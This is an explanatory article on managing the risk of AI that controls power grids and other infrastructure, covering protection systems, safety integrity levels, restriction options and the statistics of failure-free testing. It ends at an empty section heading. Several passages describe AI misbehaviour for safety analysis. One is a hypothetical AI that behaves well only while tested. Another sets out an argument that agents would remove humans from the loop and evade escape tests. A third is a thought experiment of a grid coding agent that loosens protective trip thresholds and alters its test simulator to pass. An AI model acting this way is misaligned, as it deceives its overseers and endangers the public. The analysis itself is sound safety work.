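# Risk management for AI systems that control infrastructure: restrictions, predictability tests and simulation before deployment

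## What it means for an AI system to control infrastructure

Infrastructure control means adjusting physical equipment, such as valves, pumps, switches and generators, to keep a public service running within safe limits. Utilities have automated much of this work for decades, mostly with programs in which engineers wrote every rule. AI systems are beginning to take over parts of it in power grids, water works, industrial plants and communication networks. Many of these count as critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy, though legal definitions vary by country. One wrong action in these systems can injure many people or cut off service to them.

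Three safeguards recur in proposals for managing this risk. Restriction means barring AI from certain equipment or actions by law or company rule. Predictability testing means running the system repeatedly on identical and slightly altered tasks to find out whether anyone can foresee what it will do. Simulation before deployment means letting the AI operate a computer model of the plant long enough to estimate how often it would cause a catastrophe, and giving it real control only if the estimate is low enough. This kind of decision point is called a deployment gate. How much each safeguard can achieve depends on how the AI is connected to the equipment and on what else limits the damage when the AI makes a mistake.

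### Control loops and operational technology

The basic unit of automatic control is the control loop. In a water tank that must stay filled to three metres, for example, a sensor measures the level. A controller compares the measurement with the target (the set point) and sends a command to an actuator, here a pump, which changes the physical process. If a burst main starts to drain the tank, the sensor registers the fall and the cycle repeats. *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the same parts and calls an outside event like the burst main a disturbance.

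Each command the system sends changes the next measurement, so mistakes carry over from one cycle to the next. If a faulty sensor reports a full tank as half empty, the pump keeps running, and the system cannot detect the error from that sensor's signal.

Engineers call the computers and devices that monitor or move physical equipment operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from office computing. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), a draft revision of its guidance for operators, includes building automation and transport systems alongside industrial control. The Purdue Model, a widely accepted scheme, arranges OT in layers. Sensors and actuators are at the bottom. The layer above contains local controllers, small computers that each run one or a few control loops. The next layer contains supervisory systems, which gather data from a whole process and display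 it in the control room, where human operators follow alarms and change set points. A further layer coordinates the site, and office networks are at the top.

According to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight partner agencies, operators typically use predictive machine-learning models in the plant layers and language models in the office layers, potentially on data exported from the plant. A language-model agent that sends commands to pumps or breakers therefore crosses a boundary that operators have usually kept. One practical obstacle is that AI may be too slow to meet the strict timing requirements of operational technology. But a slow system can still have a great deal of influence if it changes a set point every few minutes and a conventional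 controller makes the fast adjustments needed to reach it.

### Protection systems

Most hazardous equipment has a second set of devices that act regardless of what the controller does. HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes trips from interlocks. A trip forces the equipment into a safe state when it detects that the process has passed a safe limit, for instance by cutting the power. An interlock blocks a dangerous command before it takes effect, whether a person or the control system issued it. On a power line, the usual trip is a relay that opens a circuit breaker when the current or voltage leaves its permitted range.

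Safety standards set low limits on how reliable designers may assume an ordinary controller to be. IEC (2003), the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard 61511-1 for the process industries, forbids designers to assume that a control system built outside the standard will have a dangerous failure less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. If they also count that system as a layer of protection, they may claim only that it reduces risk by a factor of less than ten. These limits apply to conventional controllers with long service records, and there seems to be little reason to let designers initially assume more of an AI controller.

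A protection system provides its rated level of protection only if it is separate from the control system. The IEC's test is that neither a failure in the ordinary control functions nor programming access to them can cause a dangerous failure of the protection. A system fails this test if the agent holds the password to the relay settings. It also fails if the agent and the relay read the same voltage sensor, because one bad reading then misleads the agent and disables the relay at the same time. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail together because they share a weakness.

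In a factory, the safe state is often "off", but electricity and water customers need the equipment to stay on. A trip that saves a transformer may also cut people off, and a line that trips pushes its load onto neighbouring lines, which may trip in turn. Protection is therefore better at limiting equipment damage from a bad controller than at limiting outages.

### Advice, supervised control and closed-loop control

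In advisory use, the AI recommends an action, and a person decides and acts. In supervised control, the AI prepares the command, and the equipment carries it out once a person has approved it. In closed-loop control, the AI's output changes the equipment without a person approving each action. Control is still closed-loop when an operator watches the screen and can stop the system, because the AI acts before the operator can judge the action. CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them, and it advises operators to limit such control where no human is in the loop.

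HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action about one time in ten when it is needed. It allows a figure of one in a hundred only where the company has taken exceptional care with alarms, instructions and training. These figures are for people responding to plant alarms, which is a different task from approving an AI system's proposals. An operator who has seen several hundred sound proposals in a row may well check the next one less carefully.

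Safety rules can also cover systems that only give advice. IEC (2004), a short guide to the general functional safety standard IEC 61508, lists decision-support tools as safety-related systems when their erroneous results affect safety.

### Optimisers, neural networks and language-model agents

"AI" covers controllers that have little in common, and they go wrong in different ways.

A fixed optimiser solves the same stated problem at every step. For solar plants along a power line, it might choose the outputs p₁, …, pₙ that maximise the total p₁ + … + pₙ while keeping the voltage at every point between a minimum and a maximum and the current in every section below the line's rating. An engineer can read the goal and the conditions. The usual danger is a wrong model of the network, for example one that shows a switch as closed when a repair crew has opened it.

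Training a neural-network controller adjusts a large set of internal numbers until the network's commands score well on past data or in a simulator. The trained network then turns measurements directly into commands. The same measurements usually give the same command, but nobody can tell by reading the numbers what the network will do in a situation unlike its training. CISA warns that accuracy may also drift over time, for instance after the operator changes the production process.

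A language-model agent reads text and measurements, reasons in words and acts by calling software tools. It can use information that the other two ignore, such as a maintenance note about an unreliable sensor. It can also take any action its tools permit, whether or not the task calls for it. Developers usually build randomness into language models, so the same input can produce different outputs, and the models sometimes hallucinate, producing plausible but false information. CISA says that AI of this sort "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

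Real systems often combine the three. For example, an agent may call an optimiser and pass on its answer. Even if the optimiser has a long record of good performance, that record covers only part of what the agent can do.

### Risk and the targets that older fields set

Safety engineers measure risk by combining how bad an event would be with how often to expect it. IEC's guide illustrates this with a machine that has a rotating blade under a hinged cover. The hazard analysis determines what the safety function must do, which is to stop the blade within one second once the cover lifts by five millimetres. The risk assessment determines how reliably it must do so, based on whether a failure would cause a bruise or an amputation and whether workers lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month.

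IEC 61508 expresses how surely a safety function must work in four safety integrity levels (SILs), with level 4 the strictest. It has two scales for these levels, and the choice between them depends on how often the plant needs the function. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) explains that a low-demand function acts only when called upon, at most once a year. A high-demand function also acts only when called upon, but more than once a year, while a continuous function keeps the equipment safe as part of normal operation.

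| Level | Low demand: probability of failure when needed | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour | Hourly figure as average years between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 |

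The hourly figures are those of IEC's process-industry standard. The low-demand figures, as the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs tabulates them, match that standard's risk-reduction factors, which run from 10 to 100 at level 1 up to 10,000 to 100,000 at level 4. The two scales are not interchangeable. A relay that waits for trouble belongs on the low-demand scale as long as trouble is rare. A controller that acts all day, and whose own mistakes are the danger, belongs on the hourly one. Where a protection system backs up a controller, and the two are independent, the numbers multiply:

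frequency of accidents = frequency of dangerous situations × probability that the protection fails when needed

IEC tells process plants to avoid depending on a single Level 4 function where they reasonably can, because that level is so hard to achieve and maintain. According to the standard, engineers can assess many systematic causes of failure only qualitatively. Systematic failures come from errors in specification, design or software, rather than from parts wearing out at a measurable rate. An AI controller's bad decisions are mostly systematic failures, so the SIL table is a good way to state a target for AI but a poor guide to whether a particular system meets it.

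Civil aviation has the best-known target for failure rates. Under *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on systems in large aircraft, more severe failures must be rarer. A failure that could cause serious or fatal injury to a small number of people is limited to an average probability of about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. For a catastrophic failure, one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, the limit is about 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion flight hours.

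The limit of one per billion flight hours came from fairly rough estimates. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a limit of one per ten million hours for all system failures combined. They then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic system failures and divided the limit equally, leaving one per billion hours for each failure condition. The FAA states that this figure is not an accident-rate goal. Meeting it is also not enough, because the safety objectives require that no single failure lead to catastrophe, and a good calculation does not outweigh experience showing that the failure can occur. A grid operator who adopted the single-failure rule would have to reject any design in which one bad decision by the AI could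 by itself cause a catastrophe.

### An invented example: solar plants on one feeder

In an invented example, a utility operates a feeder, a line that connects a substation to nearby customers, with several solar plants along it. Each plant has an export limit, the most power it may send into the line. On a sunny afternoon when local demand is low, too much solar power raises the voltage. A language-model agent reads the measurements, the weather forecast and the repair crews' notes, and raises or lowers the export limits in closed-loop control, making 50 decisions a day.

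Before any testing, the utility lists the physical states it considers catastrophic, such as a voltage high enough to start fires in customers' homes, or damage that leaves the whole feeder without power for days. The utility tolerates a combined rate of one catastrophic outcome in 1,000 years.

Fifty decisions a day make 18,250 a year, so the target allows one catastrophe in 18.25 million decisions. That is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ catastrophes per hour, near the strict end of SIL 2 and roughly a hundred times more lenient than aviation's limit for a single failure condition. The target applies to one feeder, so if the utility installed the same agent on 1,000 feeders and each just met the target, the utility should expect about one catastrophe a year.

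Protection relays can make the limit on the agent much less strict. If the relays fail on one demand in a hundred, the utility can still meet its target with an agent that creates a dangerous situation once in ten years, or once in 182,500 decisions. That rate is just within what IEC's standard would let a designer assume for an ordinary control system. The calculation holds only while the relays are independent of the agent and cover every state on the list. If the relays and the agent depend on the same voltage sensor, the utility can no longer multiply the two figures, and in the worst case the agent alone has to meet the limit of one in 18.25 million decisions.

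## Arguments for and against restricting AI control

The utility in the solar example could avoid calculating failure rates by never giving the agent control. Several researchers recommend something close to this for infrastructure, but for different reasons, which lead to different rules.

### Keeping the ability to switch AI off

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) recommends two limits on where companies deploy AI. Companies should not be able to deploy it in high-risk settings until its safety has been "conclusively demonstrated", and they should not deploy it where shutting it down would be "extremely costly or infeasible, such as in critical infrastructure". Proof of safety would lift the first limit but not the second, because the second is meant to let people turn off a system they have misjudged.

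One fictional example of the danger is an AI that learns to behave well only because its developer is testing it. It passes every test and is helpful at first, so its users give it more power and supervise it less. By the time it starts pursuing its own goals, so many people rely on it that shutting it down would be extremely disruptive. Ordinary faults raise the same problem. An operator who discovers that an agent has been misreading a sensor for a month needs to disconnect the agent that day.

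Disconnecting the AI does more harm in some systems than in others. On the solar feeder, the utility can fix every export limit at a low value that is safe in any weather. It loses some solar power, but no customers lose electricity. A utility that runs 100,000 batteries and solar plants through an agent, and has let its control-room staff go, has no such fallback. A regulator could check whether operators have a fallback by requiring them to run without the AI for a day every few months.

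Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI control of infrastructure to become harder to reverse. In early 2024, *Critical Risks*, an analysis from the Mercatus Center, a US research centre wary of broad regulation, described AI as not widely used in water, power or pipelines. *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton and colleagues' paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes it as becoming essential to managing the energy grid, with few guardrails in place. As AI displaces workers, fewer people will be able to step in or undo a decision. Pendleton and colleagues compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since.

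AI also depends on infrastructure, because it needs data centres, which need power, water and telecommunications. An agent that runs in a distant data centre may therefore fail during the blackout it is supposed to help end. The Carnegie paper recommends building in resilience now, while investment in AI is strong enough to cover the cost, and does not call for a ban.

### Agents that tests may not be able to clear

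Cohen, Kolt and colleagues would intervene earlier, when developers build the systems. Their *Science* article, *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), is about the risk of human extinction from long-term planning agents, especially those that plan over long periods far more effectively than people. When developers train such an agent to maximise a reward and at some point withhold that reward, the agent has a strong incentive to remove people from the loop if it can. They argue that tests are unlikely to uncover this tendency in a sufficiently capable agent, so governments should not allow developers to build one. They propose mandatory reporting and production controls to enforce the rule.

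CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the research centre where Cohen was a fellow, describes a dilemma in testing whether a system would escape human control. If the tester offers only a fake chance to escape, a capable agent may recognise the fake and behave well, much as Volkswagen's engine software lowered emissions only under laboratory conditions. If the chance is real, the test is dangerous because the system could escape.

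This reasoning gives no reason to distrust tests for mistakes that an agent is not hiding, such as misreading a maintenance note. It also seems to apply poorly to a simple optimiser that sets export limits for the next half hour. It is less clear whether it applies to a language-model agent, because the agent's task on the feeder may be narrow but the general-purpose model underneath may be able to plan far beyond that task.

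Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, shares the concern about extinction but would instead regulate agents by how far they operate autonomously. Existing rules often use the scale of computing as a proxy for danger, which Osogami considers inadequate for agents whose abilities come mainly from computation at the time of use. A utility can apply Osogami's measure more easily than a test of planning ability, because it can observe how long an agent acts without human involvement.

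### How a capable agent could cause a catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) model the worry about powerful agents mathematically in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In their model, a designer has preferences over outcomes but cannot write them down exactly. The agent instead receives a substitute score, or proxy, and uses its knowledge of the environment to choose the course of action with the highest expected score. The proxy is consequentialist, meaning that it scores outcomes and ignores the actions that produced them.

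They define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines:

- **V₀** is the best value the designer can expect from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's preferences. Such a policy is useless but harmless in their examples, like an untrained robot that falls over and stays down.
- **V̄** is the best value the designer can expect when a highly capable agent pursues a goal chosen without that information. In the cases that concern them, this is close to zero and far below V₀.

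Performance is catastrophic when it falls below a threshold, V†, between the two. For a power grid, V₀ is the value of running the grid as people run it today. A utility that starts from a list of unacceptable physical states would still have to place each one on this scale.

The main theorem gives the least information a proxy must contain to keep a capable agent above the threshold:

information in the proxy ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

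The information is the number of bits the proxy conveys about the designer's real preferences. Attainability, p, is the chance that a capable agent aiming at one exact outcome could bring it about, averaged over possible environments, for the outcome with the highest average. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the value behind the lower baseline. As V̄ and σ̄ approach zero, D grows without limit.

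D roughly reflects the work of picking out a safe outcome. Because that outcome may turn out to be impossible, the designer also needs about 1/p fallbacks. For an agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries, which is more than any designer could supply.

Those figures may overstate the burden. The formula gives the information needed to reach any safe outcome, which can be far less than a full description of one. If V† is 0.5, and p and V̄ + σ̄/2 are both one in a billion, the lower bound is about 14 billion bits, or less than two gigabytes. A designer could supply that much information, although meeting the minimum would not guarantee safety. The impossibility argument holds only if safe outcomes are far rarer, or far harder to attain, than in this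 example.

The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one outcome is terrible learns nothing about a nearly identical one. A second theorem groups outcomes that share a value, but still assumes that the groups are independent of one another. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping may not help much, because a whole group can be about as hard to reach as one of its members. Power engineering has more structure than this, since a single voltage limit rules out an enormous number of outcomes. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can patch any failure they have identified, but are concerned about the failures nobody has listed.

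Both theorems assume that what is possible gives no information about what is desirable, and that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. They leave open what happens when people keep correcting the objective, and whether systems are safe if they stop learning before release, which is how companies often deploy AI.

Their infrastructure thought experiment concerns a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. The agent's proxy objective depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes periodic tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective trips, so the agent reduces the count by loosening the thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The agent scores well on both measures, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises.

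This agent can change the protection settings and the simulator that tests its own work. A utility can take away both powers without improving the agent's objective, and the IEC's separation test already rules out access that could disable the protection. The agent might still lower the outage count in other ways, such as recording outages as planned maintenance, but it could no longer do so by disabling the protection.

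The argument depends on the agent being very competent. Marklund and colleagues say that random or simple behaviour is safe under their conditions, and that a coding agent acting at random would struggle even to get a change accepted. That is plausible where people review the code, but wrong for closed-loop control, where one random command can open the breaker that supplies a hospital. Operators of physical equipment have to worry about agents that are too weak or too strong, and a more capable model may reduce the first danger while increasing the second.

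A third theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, favours limits over a complete ban. However little information the designer can supply, some proxy combined with some limit on how hard the agent optimises gives better results than V₀, provided that some of the best uninformed policies would do better than others. The limit is a penalty for straying from a default way of acting. The theorem proves that a suitable limit exists but gives no method for finding it.

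### What restriction would cost

The Mercatus Center cites a 2019 Google project that predicted the output of wind farms 36 hours ahead and raised revenue per megawatt-hour by 20 per cent. A ban on AI control would not have prevented that gain, because forecasting does not require control of the turbines. The disadvantage of a ban is clearer in tasks such as coordinating thousands of small devices on a grid. Control room staff could not reset the export limits on thousands of feeders every few minutes, so without automation the utility would have to set the limits low and waste power on sunny afternoons.

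Some tasks must be done faster than people can react. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, accept fully automated AI for balancing loads within milliseconds and for stopping cascading electrical failures, provided the design has other safeguards. The realistic alternative in these cases is a conventional program, so an AI system has to improve on that program's record to justify replacing it.

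In other cases, the alternative to AI is a human operator, and people also cause disasters. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how an inadequately prepared night shift mishandled a safety test at Chernobyl in 1986. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a maintenance tag covered the lights that showed a valve's position, and the operators did not notice that the valve was closed. Sharma and Pursiainen add that stress and information overload impair human judgement in a crisis. They also think a crisis is when AI is most likely to encounter conditions outside its training.

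If a utility's staff let a feeder reach a dangerous state once in five years, and an agent would do so once in ten, refusing the agent leaves customers less safe on average. But operators on different feeders mostly make mistakes at different times, while copies of one model can all make the same mistake on the same afternoon. A thousand small failures are much harder to manage at once than spread over years. The Mercatus Center also notes that weaknesses in a general-purpose model can pass into the systems that companies build from it.

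### What "critical infrastructure" includes

The Mercatus Center accepts that power and water may be reasonable targets for regulation, but it objects to how broadly US law defines critical infrastructure. The definition covers 16 sectors. The chemicals sector includes cosmetics and perfumes, and the commercial facilities sector includes casinos, hotels and 2.1 million office buildings and shopping centres. According to government figures, three of the sectors account for more than half of the US economy. The category became so broad because its original purpose was to share information about threats, and a broad definition does little harm for that purpose.

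Regulators given this category would have to choose their own priorities, and companies could wait years to learn whether a rule applied to them. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar tried to define a narrower category in a 2023 bill, which covered only AI with a significant effect on "direct management and operation". The Mercatus Center argues that this would still include driverless taxis and the cooling systems of data centres. It recommends that Congress instead define a short list of systemically important assets. This is a good objection to careless drafting, but not to restricting a named function, such as changing the settings of a protection relay.

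### Control through advice

A rule against closed-loop control can also fail without anyone breaking it. If the feeder agent only recommends export limits but the operator approves them out of habit, the agent controls the feeder in practice, even though the utility's documents call it an adviser. Sharma and Pursiainen describe a related problem, in which a constant stream of AI alerts and suggestions overloads operators, who then respond late or make mistakes.

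A utility can measure this drift by occasionally inserting recommendations it knows are wrong, while protecting the equipment from their effects, and counting how many the operators reject. If operators approve most of them, human approval adds little protection, and the utility should judge the agent as if it were in closed-loop control.

### Four forms of restriction

| Restriction | Rule for the solar feeder | Remaining problem |
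|---|---|---|
| Ban by sector | No AI may control any part of a power network | Staff may follow AI advice automatically |
| Ban by function | The agent may set export limits but may not change relays or their settings | Bad export limits can still cause outages |
| Cap on authority | The agent may change each limit only by a small amount without approval | Many agents may make the same permitted change at once |
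| Permission conditional on evidence | The agent gains control once the utility shows that it meets the target | The evidence may be wrong or out of date |

Some developers already impose a sector ban through their licences. Meta forbids using its Llama 3 models for "operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery", and the copy of the Llama 4 licence in ScanCode LicenseDB contains the same words. Enforcement is doubtful because a utility can run these models on its own computers, where Meta cannot monitor their use. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies.

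Banning AI from protection systems has less of a downside, because conventional relays already do that work and engineers know how often they fail. The ban also keeps the relays independent of the AI agent, so a utility can multiply their failure rates to estimate the chance that both fail. A ban is harder to justify for stopping cascading failures, where Sharma and Pursiainen would allow AI to act alone. If fixed rules can stop a cascade, the ban has no downside, but if stopping it requires network-wide coordination that fixed rules cannot manage, the ban could make a large blackout more likely.

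In *Using Operator in line with our policies*, OpenAI tells users of its ChatGPT agent not to automate decisions about managing critical infrastructure without human involvement. Sharma and Pursiainen would vary the restrictions by task. They would let AI handle steady operation under supervision, require a person's approval to restore service after a failure, and leave crisis strategy to people. Staff would then have to take control when conditions are hardest, so Sharma and Pursiainen also call for regular exercises and simulator training.

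A cap can also be a physical limit, which works whether the agent is incompetent or too clever. Engineers can calculate a range of export limits that keeps the feeder's voltage safe whatever the agent chooses within it. They also have to check the agents' combined effect, because if 1,000 of them each make a permitted change of 200 kilowatts in the same direction, the wider grid has to absorb 200 megawatts.

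Conditional permission is the only one of the four options that lets an agent gain more control by demonstrating safety, and its effect depends on the standard of evidence. Requiring conclusive proof of safety would amount to a ban, because no finite set of tests can provide it. If Cohen and colleagues are right about highly capable planning agents, no standard of testing can justify giving them control. For less capable systems, a utility could reasonably begin with a function ban and a tight cap, and loosen the cap as evidence accumulates.

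Good performance can hide a serious flaw in an AI system, even over a long period without an accident, which is the most obvious evidence of safety. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of KataGo, an AI that plays the board game Go far better than most people. Researchers found a weakness that let human amateurs beat it consistently. Its wins against opponents who did not know about the weakness had not revealed it.

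## What a record without failures can prove

A long run without accidents is evidence of safety, and statisticians can calculate how strong that evidence is. The simplest calculation assumes that every trial has the same chance of failing and that no trial affects another. Infrastructure rarely meets those conditions, so this calculation tends to make the AI look safer than the record justifies.

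### Three divided by the number of trials

Let p be the probability that a single trial fails. The chance that n trials all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean record takes remarkable luck. The usual upper bound on p is the value at which that luck has a probability of only 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

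p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the probability of failure per trial is below about one in 100. To claim with the same confidence that it is below one in a million, the tester needs about three million trials without a failure.

| Limit to demonstrate | Clean record needed | With 1,000 identical, independent copies |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation: one failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years | 340 years |
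| Solar feeder: one catastrophe in 18.25 million decisions | 55 million decisions, or 3,000 years | 3 years |
| Solar agent backed by independent relays: one dangerous situation in 182,500 decisions | 550,000 decisions, or 30 years | 11 days |

"95 per cent confidence" means that an agent that fails more often than the limit allows would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of producing such a record. It does not mean that the agent is 95 per cent likely to be safe.

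A good system can also fail the test. An agent that exactly meets the feeder target has only a 5 per cent chance of getting through 55 million decisions without a catastrophe. An agent ten times better than the target has a 74 per cent chance, and one almost 60 times better has a 95 per cent chance. If one catastrophe happens during the test, the utility needs about 4,700 feeder-years in total, with no second catastrophe, to make the same claim.

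### Why testing cannot reach the lowest rates

Software engineers ran into this limit when computers took over flight controls. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) analyzes it with Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with test results. For an observer with no useful prior belief, the chance that a system survives another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, this observer should give the system even odds of surviving another 1,000, while even odds of surviving another billion hours would require a billion hours without failure.

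Finding and fixing faults improves reliability less and less as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini analysed data from a command and control system in which total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that rarely cause failures remain. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

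Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Just waiting for the first failure would take 1.1 million years on average with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

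By their arithmetic, slow systems that engineers can test quickly are an exception. If a system handles one input a day in service and a test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.1 million years shrink to about 16 months. The solar agent is fairly slow, at 50 decisions a day. If simulating one decision takes ten seconds, 55 million of them take 17 years on one computer but only about six days on 1,000. Some sampling methods also reach rare failures with far fewer runs. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that fast, cheap computers have made very large simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the simulated setting is accurate and whether the program that marks each result as a success or failure can be trusted.

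The problem is harder to avoid for self-driving cars, because much of the case for their safety rests on driving in real traffic. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the (1 − p)ⁿ formula to the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers, with an 80 per cent chance that the test detects the difference, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet.

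Comparisons are much easier when the events are common and the difference is large. Suppose a utility knows that its staff let each feeder reach a dangerous state once every five years, and the agent's true rate is once every ten. Running the agent on 100 feeders for about a year would give the utility roughly a four-in-five chance of showing that the agent is better. The results would not show how often those dangerous states would end in catastrophe.

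*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate extreme reliability that way. Aviation's software guidance asked for good development practice instead of a failure probability. Littlewood and Strigini object that good practice does not guarantee the required reliability, and that there is little hard evidence of how much it raises the chance of achieving it.

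They prefer to design the plant so that the software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s did this by forbidding designers to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Independent relays likewise lower the reliability required of the solar agent, so the failure-free record it needs falls from 3,000 years to 30.

### What earlier evidence can add

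A utility usually knows something about a system before testing it, such as how engineers verified its safety devices. Ordinary Bayesian inference can use that knowledge, but it requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible range of failure rates. Few people can justify one, and when the test produces no failures, the distribution's arbitrary details can determine the result.

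Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask the assessor for a design goal, ε, and a prior confidence, θ, that the system meets it. They then search all the prior distributions that fit those two numbers and report the least favourable result. For any limit p above ε, after n trials without failure:

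confidence that the failure rate is at most p ≥ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

In the worst case, the system either barely meets the goal or is only slightly worse than p, and these two possibilities are the hardest to tell apart by testing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that the worst-case answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as the assessor specifies more of the prior.

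Zhao and colleagues apply the method to the same human death rate as Kalra and Paddock, and set a design goal of a death rate 100 times lower. An assessor who starts out 90 per cent confident that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, while one who starts out 10 per cent confident needs 476 million.

With a goal 100 times stricter than the feeder target, the same formula gives about 750 years at 90 per cent prior confidence and 5,200 years at 10 per cent. An assessor who was 95 per cent confident at the start would need no trials. The method therefore shifts much of the burden of proof from the test to the prior, which someone has to justify.

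For a language-model agent, a prior of 90 per cent would be hard to defend. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no other information should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the chance that the next product falls short is still one in twelve, even assuming the products are alike. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing confidence on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. On the feeder, these would be the relays and a fixed range of safe export limits.

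Under the worst-case approach, no amount of failure-free testing can support a claim stricter than the design goal. The approach also requires much more testing when failures occur. In an example with 43 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles to support a death rate 20 per cent below that of human drivers, while the other methods require between 5 and 6.4 billion.

### Updates and a changing grid

All of these calculations apply to one version of a system. A correction can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. They see no way to regain confidence except to run the new version for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. This is a serious problem for language-model agents because developers release new models several times a year. Even with 1,000 feeders, a utility would probably replace the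 model before completing the three-year test.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of an old version's record can count towards a new version. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles it needed without a failure. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99 per cent certain, it needs another 19 million miles, and at 80 per cent it needs another 170 million.

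The last figure is larger than the one for the original test because the method assumes an 80 per cent chance that the new version is as good as its predecessor, but no other prior confidence in it. An assessor with independent grounds for trusting the new version might do better to test it from scratch. If the agent has a new underlying model, 80 per cent may be too high unless the utility has compared the two versions closely. Rewording the agent's instructions could also change its behaviour, so the utility should treat the reworded agent as a new version.

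An agent's record is accurate only for the grid conditions in which it was collected, and those can change even if the agent does not. Suppose an agent causes a catastrophe once in 10,000 decisions when a feeder takes its power from a neighbouring substation, and never otherwise. If the feeder is supplied this way for one decision in 2,000, the overall rate is one in 20 million, just inside the target. If repair work later raises the share to one in 20, the rate becomes one in 200,000, about 90 times the target.

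Butler and Finelli note that a failure probability that varies over time requires even more testing than a constant one, because the tester has to estimate it separately for each period. A utility can at least record how many of its clean decisions came from each season, load level and switching arrangement. Anyone who reads the total of 55 million can then also see that only a few hundred came from storms.

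Adding feeders does not solve this problem, because neighbouring feeders share the same weather. Running the agent on 1,000 feeders for three years gives 3,000 feeder-years but only three years of regional weather. If the danger is a heatwave that would mislead every copy of the agent at once, only those three years count, and we can conclude from the 3/n rule only that such events happen less than about once a year. The 11-day trial in the table provides even weaker evidence. Telephone switches in the US Bell system reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

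*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that more failure-free tests can eventually lower a conservative assessor's confidence when the prior evidence is weak and the assessor cannot rule out correlation between tests. A long series of successes may come from a very reliable system, or from one that fails slightly too often and whose failures come in clusters.

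### Accidents that need several errors

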